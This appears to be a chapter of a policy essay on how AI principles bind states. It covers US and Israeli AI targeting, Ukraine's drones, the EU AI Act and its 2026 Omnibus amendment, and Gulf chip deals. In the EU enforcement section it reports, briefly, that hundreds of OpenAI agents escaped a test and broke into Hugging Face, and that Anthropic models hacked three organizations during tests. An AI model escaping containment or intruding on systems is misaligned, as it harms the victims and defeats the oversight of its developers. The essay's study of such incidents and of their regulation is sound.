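Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that within a week, American military analysts had completed the first two stages of a damage assessment, which indicated that an American strike was probably responsible. By early July, commanders had not ordered the third stage, in which analysts normally re-examine all the relevant intelligence.

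Cohen's sources thought leaders were trying to limit the damage to themselves. A year earlier, a third-stage assessment had contradicted President Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear sites, and Hegseth's department later fired the head of the agency that wrote it. A US official said instead that an investigation by a general from outside Central Command had replaced the third stage. The general submitted his findings in April. Central Command then kept them for further work, which the official attributed to failures that went back years.

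In March more than 120 House Democrats wrote to Hegseth asking specifically about the role of the Maven software, and the Pentagon declined to answer publicly while the investigation continued. Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, asked in a letter of 24 July how analysts can report doubts about a target and why the school had stayed on the list for years. When asked that month whether he would release the findings, Trump said he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

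A fact-finding mission for the UN Human Rights Council went further on 17 September, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, as Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports. The mission concluded that the missiles had hit the building they were aimed at, and that the United States had known of a substantial risk that the target was civilian and acted recklessly. It did not conclude that anyone had set out to kill schoolchildren. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

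The mission's account of the intelligence differs from Bloomberg's. According to Reuters, the mission found that the United States relied on information that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Bloomberg's sources don't seem to have mentioned this. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, which is not legally binding. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

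### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Israel never endorsed the US-led declaration, and it attended the 2023 summit in The Hague without signing the call to action. Critics therefore can't accuse it of violating either document, but the laws of war bind it as they bind the United States.

Israel's army used two targeting systems in Gaza. Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets, while Lavender marks people as suspected militants. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, who said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians early in the war. By their account, officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorizing a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, and knew from a sample that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026)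 repeats the 20-second and 10% figures.

If both numbers are right, the list contained about 3,700 people whom the system should not have marked. Many of them may never have come under attack. At 20 seconds per person, one officer could get through the list in about 206 hours, or roughly 26 eight-hour days. Twenty seconds is enough time to read a name and listen to a voice, but hardly enough to find out why the software suspected someone.

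The Israeli army denied the central claim, saying that it did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it met legal requirements. The two accounts differ on what the system produced and how carefully officers checked it. Outsiders have seen neither the software nor the records of individual decisions.

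Later work supported parts of the reporting but did not settle that dispute. In September 2024 Human Rights Watch warned that the army's digital tools relied on incomplete data and inexact estimates, which could increase the danger to civilians. In December 2024 the *New York Times* reported that, from the first day of the war, Israeli commanders had let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. The army acknowledged changing its rules but said it followed the law. More careful software could not have undone such an order, because people had decided how many deaths to accept.

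### Ukraine's drones

Ukraine endorsed the A Coruña principles on military AI, which call for rigorous testing. Its forces use software to combine drone video and other intelligence, and some of their drones can steer themselves through the last part of an attack after a pilot has picked the target. They use self-steering drones mainly because Russian jamming cuts the link between pilot and drone.

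Kateryna Bondar reported in a 2025 study for CSIS, a Washington think tank, that autonomous navigation could raise the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. That figure measures only whether drones hit the targets their pilots chose, not whether the pilots chose well. Recognizing targets automatically is harder. A Ukrainian drone developer named Matviyuk told Air Force Times that automatic targeting detects fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged.

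Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, presents Matviyuk as recognizing in the Minab strike a danger of semi-autonomous warfare familiar from his work, that a weapon can go exactly where someone has wrongly sent it. He has a commercial interest in such weapons, but the reporting from Washington supports him on this point.

There is little public evidence about whether Ukraine complies with the norms it endorsed. A government fighting an invasion has good reason to hide how its drones work, and fewer people see a drone miss a tank in a trench line than see a missile hit a school. Ukraine would probably do much of its weapons testing even if it had endorsed no norms, because a drone that fails wastes money and may get soldiers killed.

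| State | Texts endorsed | Documented use | Main point in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Its own declaration and the summit texts of 2023 and 2024 | Maven in planning strikes on Iran | How far reliance on Maven contributed to the Minab strike |
| Israel | Neither the US-led declaration nor the Hague text | Gospel and Lavender in Gaza | What Lavender decided and how carefully officers checked it |
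| Ukraine | The A Coruña principles of 2026 | Software that combines intelligence, and drones that steer themselves | How reliably drones can recognize targets themselves |

### Did any declaration make a difference?

No public record shows that the declaration changed any decision in the Iran campaign. Commanders went ahead with old intelligence, and no civilian-protection specialist examined the school. The declaration also did not protect the staff who might have examined it. It could still have had effects that outsiders cannot see. For example, an officer trained under it may have removed a different school from a target list.

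Procedures changed afterwards, but not because of the declaration. Palantir altered its software after the deaths at Minab, and the House committee's bill is ordinary domestic legislation. The UN mission and Human Rights Watch judged the strike by the laws of war, which require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify a target and to cancel the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. It is much easier to hold a state to that duty than to a promise of "appropriate" care. Kaine's letter didn't mention the declaration either, though he could have cited its measure on training to the government that wrote it.

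The declaration calls only for states to prepare for failures. Hudson proposes a stricter rule. If there were credible evidence of grave civilian harm, the AI system would be suspended from similar missions until independent reviewers had examined the data and the approvals, and the Pentagon would have to explain publicly what part the system had played. Armies would resist this because they could lose a valuable tool in the middle of a war. In March 2026, with the Minab investigation still under way, the Pentagon made Maven a program of record, which gives it long-term funding and helps spread it across the armed forces.

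## The European Union: trustworthy AI made law, then loosened

No court could enforce the principles for military AI that the United States and Ukraine endorsed. The European Union (EU) also started with unenforceable principles, the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI of April 2019, but five years later it had turned many of them into the AI Act, a law with heavy fines. In July 2026, the EU postponed the Act's most demanding duties days before they were due to apply. The EU isn't a state, but its laws bind its 27 member states. The European Commission, its executive, proposes these laws and enforces some of them. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must agree on the text.

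### Trust as a selling point

The European Commission appointed 52 experts from industry, universities and civil society to advise it on AI. Their guidelines set seven requirements for trustworthy AI. A second report made 33 recommendations, which the Commission says guide AI towards "sustainability, growth, competitiveness, and inclusion". The Commission said it aimed to boost the EU's competitiveness and ensure trust based on EU values. Andrus Ansip, then its vice-president for digital policy, said that ethical AI could become a competitive advantage for Europe.

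This argument works only if buyers can tell careful suppliers from careless ones. A hospital can't easily inspect the software it buys, so it might pay more for a system it knew to be safe. But careless suppliers can also claim to follow voluntary guidelines, so the hospital can't rely on that claim. The Commission's commercial case for trustworthy AI was therefore also a case for making the guidelines binding.

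Metzinger, the philosopher in the expert group, had spent months drafting "red lines" with Urs Bergmann, a machine-learning specialist at the retailer Zalando. Their list included lethal autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens by the state, and AI that people can no longer understand or control. By Metzinger's account, the group's chairman, a former Nokia executive, gently asked him to take out the word "non-negotiable", and industry members later pressed for the removal of "red lines". Three weeks before publication, Metzinger (2019) wrote in slides for the European Parliament that there were "no non-negotiable Red Lines any more". According to AlgorithmWatch, a section on the long-term risks of extremely intelligent systems also disappeared. In the op-ed that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre excerpted, Metzinger called the project's name, "trustworthy AI", conceptual nonsense,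 because only people can be trustworthy.

Members of the group kept asking for prohibitions. Access Now, a digital rights organization with a seat in the group, urged the Commission to set red lines for Europe. When the Commission published a White Paper on AI in February 2020, Metzinger and his fellow philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published by Tagesspiegel Background, that it was too vague and left out crucial issues. In April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act, which began with a list of banned practices.

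### From requirements to duties

The Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI according to the risk it poses. It bans a few practices outright. It sets detailed duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants, assess credit or control a safety function in a lift. Chatbots and image generators face lighter rules on disclosure. Separate duties apply to general-purpose models, the versatile models behind chatbots and AI agents. Most of the seven requirements of 2019 have a counterpart in the Act:

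| Requirement in the guidelines | Main counterpart in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People must be able to monitor high-risk systems and stop them |
| Technical robustness and safety | High-risk systems must be accurate, robust and secure |
| Privacy and data governance | Data for high-risk systems must meet quality rules; older law covers most of privacy |
| Transparency | Chatbots must identify themselves, and AI-generated content must carry marks |
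| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Providers must look for bias in the data behind high-risk systems and reduce it |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Mostly voluntary codes |
| Accountability | Record-keeping, a public database and fines |

The Act turned one of Metzinger's three red lines into a ban, on social scoring by companies as well as governments. It doesn't ban AI that people can't control, but it requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce the risk of losing control of them. Autonomous weapons fall outside the Act, which exempts military and national security uses. That exemption was only partly the EU's choice, since its treaties leave national security to the member states. However, the EU's own defence fund, set up in 2021, may not pay for lethal autonomous weapons that allow no meaningful human control over strikes on people.

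The Act also limits what governments may do to their own citizens. Police may not scan faces live in public places, except to find missing people, prevent an imminent attack or locate suspects in serious crimes. The Parliament had voted in 2023 for a ban without these exceptions, but national governments fought to include them. This suggests that governments wanted the power to scan faces, so the remaining ban does constrain them.

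A provider that breaks the Act's rules on general-purpose models risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For banned practices, the maximum is 7% or €35 million, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). In both cases, the percentage sets the maximum once turnover exceeds €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million for breaking the rules on models and up to €1.4 billion for a banned practice.

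### Competitiveness becomes the priority

A month after the Act entered into force, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report on European competitiveness that the Commission had requested. He estimated that the EU needed to invest an extra €750–800 billion a year to keep up with the United States and China. About 70% of the leading AI models since 2017 had come from the United States. Draghi blamed fragmented markets and scarce capital as well as regulation, but he warned that overlaps between the AI Act and the EU's data protection law could hold back European developers. A year later he called for pausing the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems until the EU better understood their drawbacks.

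The Commission changed its priorities at the Paris AI summit, where Vance mocked hand-wringing about safety. On 11 February 2025 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced a plan to mobilize €200 billion for AI, much of it promised by private investors. The Commission's work programme, dated the same day, listed the proposed AI liability directive for withdrawal. The directive would have let people harmed by AI ask a court to order the disclosure of evidence and, in some cases, to presume that the system's operator had caused the harm. The Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement. The proposal had made little progress since 2022, so Vance's speech didn't cause the withdrawal. A separate law on defective products, which member states had to adopt by December 2026, covers software but doesn't compensate people wrongly refused a job by a biased system.

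The AI Continent Action Plan followed in April 2025. It aimed to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years and to help finance up to five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each. A €20 billion fund was to support them. In October the European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025), a plan to spread AI through industry and public services, described AI as giving the EU "a unique window of opportunity". By November 2026 the EU had a special envoy for industrial AI and was preparing a further industrial strategy, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

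Some of this would make sense without any rival, as would China's plan to modernize its factories. But Draghi's case rested on Europe falling behind the United States and China, and the gigafactories are meant to let Europeans train the largest models at home. So the EU is partly racing too, though it is well behind.

### What the Omnibus changed

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked the Commission to delay the Act's main duties by two years. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replied that there would be no pause and no grace period. In November the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed a delay anyway. An omnibus is a law that amends several others at once. Parliament and Council agreed on a changed version in 2026, which took effect on 27 July as the first formal amendment of the Act, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters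 into force today* (2026) points out. These are the main changes in the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026):

| Change | Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed | High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Delayed | High-risk AI in products such as toys and medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
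| Delayed | Marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| Cut | AI training for staff | Companies ensure that staff know enough | Companies take measures to support learning |
| Cut | AI in machinery | Duties under the AI Act | Duties under machinery law, due by August 2028 |
| Kept, but shortened | Registration of systems that providers consider exempt from the high-risk rules | Full entry | Two items fewer |
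| Added | AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | No specific ban | Banned from December 2026 |
| Added | The Commission's power over AI systems that model developers build on their own models | Weaker and less clearly defined | Inspections of premises, binding commitments, daily penalties |

The law also caps fines for most breaches by mid-sized companies at the lower of two amounts instead of the higher. A company with a turnover of €100 million would face a fine of at most €3 million instead of €15 million.

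The high-risk duties don't apply to systems already on sale when the duties take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. The 16-month delay therefore extends this exemption to systems that reach the market during those months. A company that starts selling a hiring system in November 2027, for example, can go on selling the same design for years without meeting the duties. Systems made for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

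The duties for general-purpose models stayed as they were, and so did the date on which the Commission could start to enforce them.

### Four months of enforcement

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order corrections and impose fines. Recent events had made enforcement more urgent. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had hacked three organizations during tests, according to Fortune. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the office's model evaluation unit had 36 people. The Omnibus promises the office "adequate resources" but gives no number.

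The office sent its first formal questions in late August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of questions went to developers of the most advanced models and covered their security, use of outside testers and monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data.

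On 11 September, Regnier told reporters that the AI Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Recall is the Act's most severe remedy. "Fully enforced" was an exaggeration, because the EU had postponed the high-risk duties six weeks earlier.

A month later, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the EU as "investigating" OpenAI and Anthropic. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, was more cautious in Lisbon on 9 November. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports her saying that requesting information was always the first step and that investigations were also possible. According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações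 da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, all the companies had answered the August questions, and on 6 November the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further ones about how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe and what the companies had changed since. By early December the Commission doesn't seem to have announced a formal investigation, an order or a fine under these powers.

Virkkunen also said that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that she had learned of some from the press. She thought the companies themselves didn't always know what their agents were doing. The probability of detection, *p* in the signalling model, is therefore well below 1 even for a regulator with a legal right to answers.

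Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the law covers these incidents. The Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. The Commission could argue that a provider's duties already applied if one of the models was on sale in Europe, or that an agent inside another company's computers is no longer being tested. If both arguments fail, the EU's rules will have the same gap as China's, which don't cover a model that a laboratory uses only internally.

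The newest ban, on non-consensual AI-generated nudes, began to apply on 2 December. That day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta about "nudification" apps on their services, but under a different law, the Digital Services Act, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

### Retreat or repair

Critics have good reason to say that the EU is abandoning its promise of trustworthy AI. It withdrew the liability proposal, and four months after denying that it would delay the Act, it proposed a delay. European manufacturers got the relief they wanted, especially for machinery. The American government attacked EU digital rules throughout. In July 2026, when Brussels announced an €890 million fine on Google under its competition rules for digital markets, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened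 "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

The Omnibus's defenders say that the high-risk rules couldn't have worked on time. The Act relies on technical standards to define, for example, adequate human oversight of a hiring system. Those standards were late, and several governments had not yet set up the authorities to check compliance. Companies would have faced fines without a settled way to show compliance. *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, stresses that the Act's basic approach survives. The Commission had proposed to start the duties once it judged the standards ready, with final deadlines of December 2027 and August 2028. Lawmakers instead made those deadlines the fixed start dates. This gave companies certainty, but the duties can no longer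 start early if the standards are ready sooner.

Late standards explain the delay but not the weaker duty on staff training or the lower fines, which simply reduce costs for business. The relief went mainly to companies that build or use high-risk systems, many of them European. The Omnibus left the duties on general-purpose models intact and gave the Commission more power over the products that model developers build on their own models. If Washington had dictated the changes, one would expect relief for general-purpose models, since American companies make most of the advanced ones. American pressure might still affect how the Commission uses its powers, but that would be much harder to detect.

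This pattern makes the EU's strictness look like less of a sacrifice. Europe has few companies that make the most advanced AI models, so tough rules for those models burden it little. In late 2023, when France thought it might have such a company in Mistral, its government joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for these models. The EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which would have burdened European manufacturers, employers and police forces much more.

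### Did earlier promises limit the loosening?

Rhetorical entrapment would predict that officials who had praised trustworthy AI for seven years would find it awkward to dismantle the law. Some of the record fits that prediction. The Commission had proposed to drop the registration requirement for providers who consider their systems exempt, and to turn companies' duty on staff training into a task for governments. The EU's data protection authorities objected in January 2026, and lawmakers kept versions of both duties. They also added the ban on sexual deepfakes. Public anger over Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, had made that ban popular, and the Commission had opened an investigation into X that January, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes.

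The Omnibus repeats the old promise in its preamble, which states that the changes should help companies comply "without reducing the level of protection" that the Act seeks. One article gives this language legal force. It lets the Commission exempt products from some of the Act's duties where other safety laws protect people equally well, but only if the exemption "does not reduce the overall level of protection". A member state or the Parliament could ask the EU's Court of Justice to annul an exemption that broke this condition. When Virkkunen announced the start of enforcement, she still described the Act as a "durable framework for trustworthy AI", according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

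But lawmakers also went further than the Commission in places. The Commission had not proposed the machinery change, and a dispute over which products to treat this way delayed the deal past April, as Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes.

The AI Act was already law, and that probably protected it more than the embarrassment of breaking a promise did. The liability directive carried the same promise of trustworthy AI, but it was only a proposal, so the Commission could withdraw it without a vote. To change the Act, the Commission needed majorities in both Parliament and Council, which took eight months. If the amendment had failed, the high-risk duties would have applied on 2 August. Opponents of the cuts could therefore bargain, whether or not anyone felt bound by the speeches of 2019.

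Enforcement has no such protection, because the Act allows the Commission to fine companies but doesn't require it to. Critics therefore have to rely on the Commission's own claims. Before August, researchers and civil-society groups urged the Commission in an open letter to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. In November another open letter, which Uuk summarizes, called on EU leaders to follow up the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. Its signatories also wanted the EU to check what companies report about their computing power and test results, since the most demanding duties depend on those reports.

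## The UAE and Saudi Arabia: responsible-AI branding and access to chips

The European Union can set rules for American AI companies because those companies want European customers. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have less leverage because they want chips that the United States controls. Both have cheap energy, empty land and rich state investment funds, and both hope to sell computing power as they have sold oil. But American companies design the best AI chips, and in 2023 the US government began to require licences for exporting them to the Gulf. It feared that the chips would end up in China, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026).

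A Gulf government that wants these chips therefore has to convince Washington that it can be trusted to host them. The Gulf's charters and summits are about not using AI to harm people, but the conditions attached to the chips are mostly about keeping China from getting access to the hardware.

### Charters, badges and summits

The UAE appointed the world's first minister for AI in 2017. Its 2024 Charter for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence has twelve principles, including safety, privacy, transparency and human oversight, but no penalties for ignoring them.

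One of the UAE's main responsible-AI bodies, the Responsible AI Future Foundation, grew out of a business partnership. Microsoft, the state-backed AI company G42 and a university in Abu Dhabi founded it in February 2025, and it promotes ethical standards in the Middle East and poorer countries. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser. The Abu Dhabi Media Office presented the foundation as part of the emirate's "responsible AI leadership" in an announcement about Microsoft's investments. The foundation may do useful research, but it is unlikely to object if G42 wants to sell a product to the Emirati police.

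Saudi Arabia's responsible-AI brand comes mainly from the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA). In 2023 SDAIA published seven AI ethics principles, including fairness, privacy and accountability. Organizations adopt them voluntarily and can earn badges for doing so. SDAIA also runs the Global AI Summit in Riyadh, first held in 2020 with the theme of AI for the good of humanity. The city hosts an international centre for AI research and ethics "under the auspices of UNESCO". UNESCO's members approve such centres, but the host country pays for them and they are not legally part of the organization.

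SDAIA writes ethics principles and also builds surveillance systems. Its Baseer platform, for example, analyses camera footage of crowds at the pilgrimage to Mecca. This clearly serves safety, since crushes there have killed many hundreds of people, but SDAIA would have to judge its own products against the principles it wrote.

The binding laws give both governments wide discretion in handling personal data. The UAE's 2021 data protection law exempts government bodies that process personal data, as well as data held by the security services. The Saudi law covers public bodies but allows exceptions for security.

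### Chips, money and a war

In April 2024 Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42. Microsoft (2024) said that a binding agreement would ensure "secure, trusted, and responsible" AI. Lim reports that the White House liked the investment because it displaced Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker (*The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment*, 2024).

The deals grew much larger after President Trump visited the Gulf in May 2025:

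| Date | What happened | Size |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | The United States and UAE announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi | 5 gigawatts planned, 1 in the first phase |
| May 2025 | Saudi Arabia launched Humain, a state-owned AI company | 18,000 Nvidia chips in the first order |
| September 2025 | Washington licensed more chips for Microsoft's data centres in the UAE | Equivalent to 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips |
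| November 2025 | Washington approved sales to G42 and Humain | Up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each |
| July 2026 | Washington let the UAE government, two Emirati companies and eight American ones receive chips in the UAE without licences | No stated limit |
| October 2026 | Humain expanded its plans with Nvidia | About 27,000 chips |

G42 is building the campus's first gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, for OpenAI. This phase is called Stargate UAE, and its other partners are Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank. In May 2025 the UAE's ambassador in Washington expected 200 megawatts to be ready in 2026 (Al Otaiba (2025), in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*). His embassy has since raised the figure to 500 megawatts.

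The November 2025 approvals were small compared with these ambitions. On the day of the approvals, Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 chips, according to KFGO, an American radio station, but the approvals allowed it to buy only 35,000, which cost about $1 billion. Humain's October 2026 plans include about 6,000 chips of the same generation, which need 14 megawatts. At that rate, 35,000 chips would need about 80 megawatts, or 8% of Stargate UAE's capacity.

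Humain now aims for 3 gigawatts by 2030 and more than 6 by 2034, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). Its first foreign anchor customer, the cloud company Nebius, has signed only a preliminary agreement. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that Humain is also borrowing. Both countries depend so heavily on Nvidia that turmoil at the company in November 2026 threatened their plans, according to Hancock's *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (2026).

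The Iran war made the UAE more valuable to Washington, but hosting American computing power also made Gulf countries targets. The July 2026 rule praised the UAE's "key role" in the American campaign, and The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* described the chips as a reward. In March, attacks had damaged two of Amazon's data-centre zones in the UAE. Six months later, Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had kept in only one of its Emirati zones, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they struck another Amazon data centre, in Bahrain, because it had provided intelligence to the American military.

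### The conditions and who checks them

The main enforcer is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control office. When it approved the November 2025 sales, the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* mentioned "rigorous security and reporting requirements" without listing them. BIS was still discussing them with G42 and Humain. The public record shows these main conditions:

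| Condition | What it guards against | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved organizations may receive the chips | Smuggling and resale | BIS, which has an export control officer in the UAE |
| Operators must know who their customers are | Chinese companies renting the chips remotely | The operators, with the two governments |
| Operators restrict access, screen staff and keep logs | Theft of chips, data or models | G42 at its own sites, under American and Emirati guidance |
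| G42 removes Huawei equipment | Chinese access to its systems | Washington, through its power over licences |
| Microsoft and G42 meet standards on security, data protection and responsible AI | Security breaches and misuse | The two companies, under their contract |

Physical smuggling is the easiest breach to detect. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said that a rack of the newest chips is about 2.4 metres tall and its servers weigh 1,600 kg, so an inspector could go to a data centre and "count the racks" (The National, 2025). But a Chinese company could rent the chips over the internet without moving any racks, so counting them would not rule out use by Chinese developers.

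G42 has offered to close this gap with what it calls a common operating picture, which would let American officials see where its chips are and who is using them. Cryptographic records would track each token, the small unit of text that a language model processes. G42 said it intended to build this system, and the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes it as a pilot. The embassy also quotes Jacob Helberg, a US official, calling it "a voluntary framework". After talks that March, the State Department promised the UAE continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

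A model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, are harder to guard than server racks because a thief can copy them. In May 2024 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that the company was considering a "vault within a vault", a separate, closely guarded part of a data centre. He also said that Microsoft could seek damages in a London arbitration court if G42 broke its obligations. That gives G42 a reason to keep its commitments, though Microsoft would have to take its own business partner to arbitration.

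### "Responsible" as "will not leak to China"

The July 2026 rule is the clearest evidence of what the US government wanted in return for treating the UAE favorably. In it, the government justifies the UAE's new status by citing military cooperation against Iran, over $1 trillion of investment in the United States, and controls on sensitive exports (Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026)). The rule does not make that status conditional on testing models for danger or respecting human rights.

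The UAE's government agencies, including its armed forces, can now receive advanced chips without a licence, and their approval has no expiry date. Approval for G42 and its cloud company, Core42, expires on 6 April 2027 unless they become American companies or BIS renews it. The users best placed to spy on residents therefore face the fewest conditions. The rule also widened the agencies' access to some goods under US "crime control" restrictions, which are meant partly to protect human rights abroad, though other limits on the exception still exclude some of these goods.

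American export-control experts told EnterpriseAM, in *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026), that they had never seen a demand like the one on G42 and didn't know how the company could meet it. G42 might have to register in an American state or sell a majority of its shares. Bloomberg reports that it has held exploratory talks about such a sale. The demand concerns who owns G42 rather than what it does with AI.

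Saudi Arabia's access to chips depends on a licence that Washington can revoke, while the UAE has a standing legal status. Ethics institutions don't explain the difference, because the two countries' institutions are roughly comparable. June Park, a political economist, suggested to EnterpriseAM that the UAE's closer defence ties and more visible export controls help explain it. Links to China are a less convincing explanation, because both countries have them. Huawei's cloud service, for instance, has operated in Saudi Arabia since 2023.

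Responsible-AI branding may have helped indirectly with access to chips. Microsoft says it consulted members of both parties in Congress while drafting its agreement with G42, and a promise of responsible AI could make the partnership easier to defend to Congress and to Microsoft's own employees. The branding also suits the US government's wider programme for exporting American AI.

### Surveillance, prison and Sudan

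In July 2024, the same summer the UAE issued its AI charter, an Abu Dhabi court sentenced 43 people to life in prison in a mass trial of 84 defendants. Many were activists, lawyers or academics who had already spent a decade in prison. The authorities accused the defendants of running a secret terrorist organization, while Human Rights Watch called the trial unfair. Ahmed Mansoor, a well-known human rights activist, received 15 more years. In 2016, researchers at Citizen Lab in Toronto had found that someone was trying to infect his phone with spyware.

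In December 2019 the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials believed the UAE was using ToTok, a popular messaging app, to spy on its users. The Associated Press then found that G42 was the sole registered shareholder of the company behind the app. One of ToTok's creators denied that it was a spying tool.

A Saudi court sentenced Mohammed al-Ghamdi, a retired teacher, to death in 2023 for criticizing the government on social media and YouTube. An appeal court overturned the sentence, and in September 2024, less than two weeks after that year's Global AI Summit, he received 30 years in prison instead. Humain's planned campus for Nebius is in Neom, a vast development from which the authorities have evicted members of the Huwaitat tribe. In 2020, security forces killed one man who refused to leave, and said he had fired first.

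None of these cases required the chips that Washington now supplies. But better AI could make such repression easier, because it can search through messages and camera footage that no police force has the staff to read or watch. Marc Owen Jones's *Digital Authoritarianism in the Middle East* (2022) documents how the Emirati and Saudi governments and their supporters have used fake accounts to flood social media. Generative AI makes such accounts easier to create and run.

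In May 2025 Amnesty International identified Chinese-made bombs and howitzers in Sudan's civil war and concluded that the UAE had almost certainly re-exported them, in breach of a UN arms embargo on Darfur. The recipient was the Rapid Support Forces, a militia that the United States had accused of genocide that January. The UAE denies arming it. Fourteen months later, the US government stated in its rule that the UAE had a trade-control system ensuring that military equipment moved "in accordance with applicable laws". If Amnesty is right, the US government either discounted the evidence or cares about diversion mainly when the goods are American and might reach China.

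### The governments' reply

Emirati officials say that they have built ministries, a university and a compliance system within a few years, and they reject the accusations about Sudan. They also have a strong case that they accept more outside checks than most buyers. They let foreign officials monitor their flagship company's computers in real time, which few governments would allow. BIS now enforces its licence requirement for advanced chips only for certain countries and for companies with Chinese or similar parents. It kept the requirement for most Emirati companies even after moving the UAE into a group of close allies. The National Law Review's *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026) corrects press reports that had made the new access sound unconditional.

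The embassy also cites the UAE's record with nuclear technology. In its 2009 agreement with the United States, the UAE made a real sacrifice by promising not to enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used fuel, the two ways to produce material for a bomb. American officials called this the "gold standard", and the embassy now uses the phrase for AI. The UAE has agreed to keep AI technology away from certain other parties, but it has not given up a comparable use of AI itself.

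Other governments also use facial recognition and buy spyware, and the US government requires few of them to have a clean human-rights record before selling them chips. This supports a complaint of double standards, but a charter still doesn't constrain the security services if it exempts them in practice.

### What Washington can enforce

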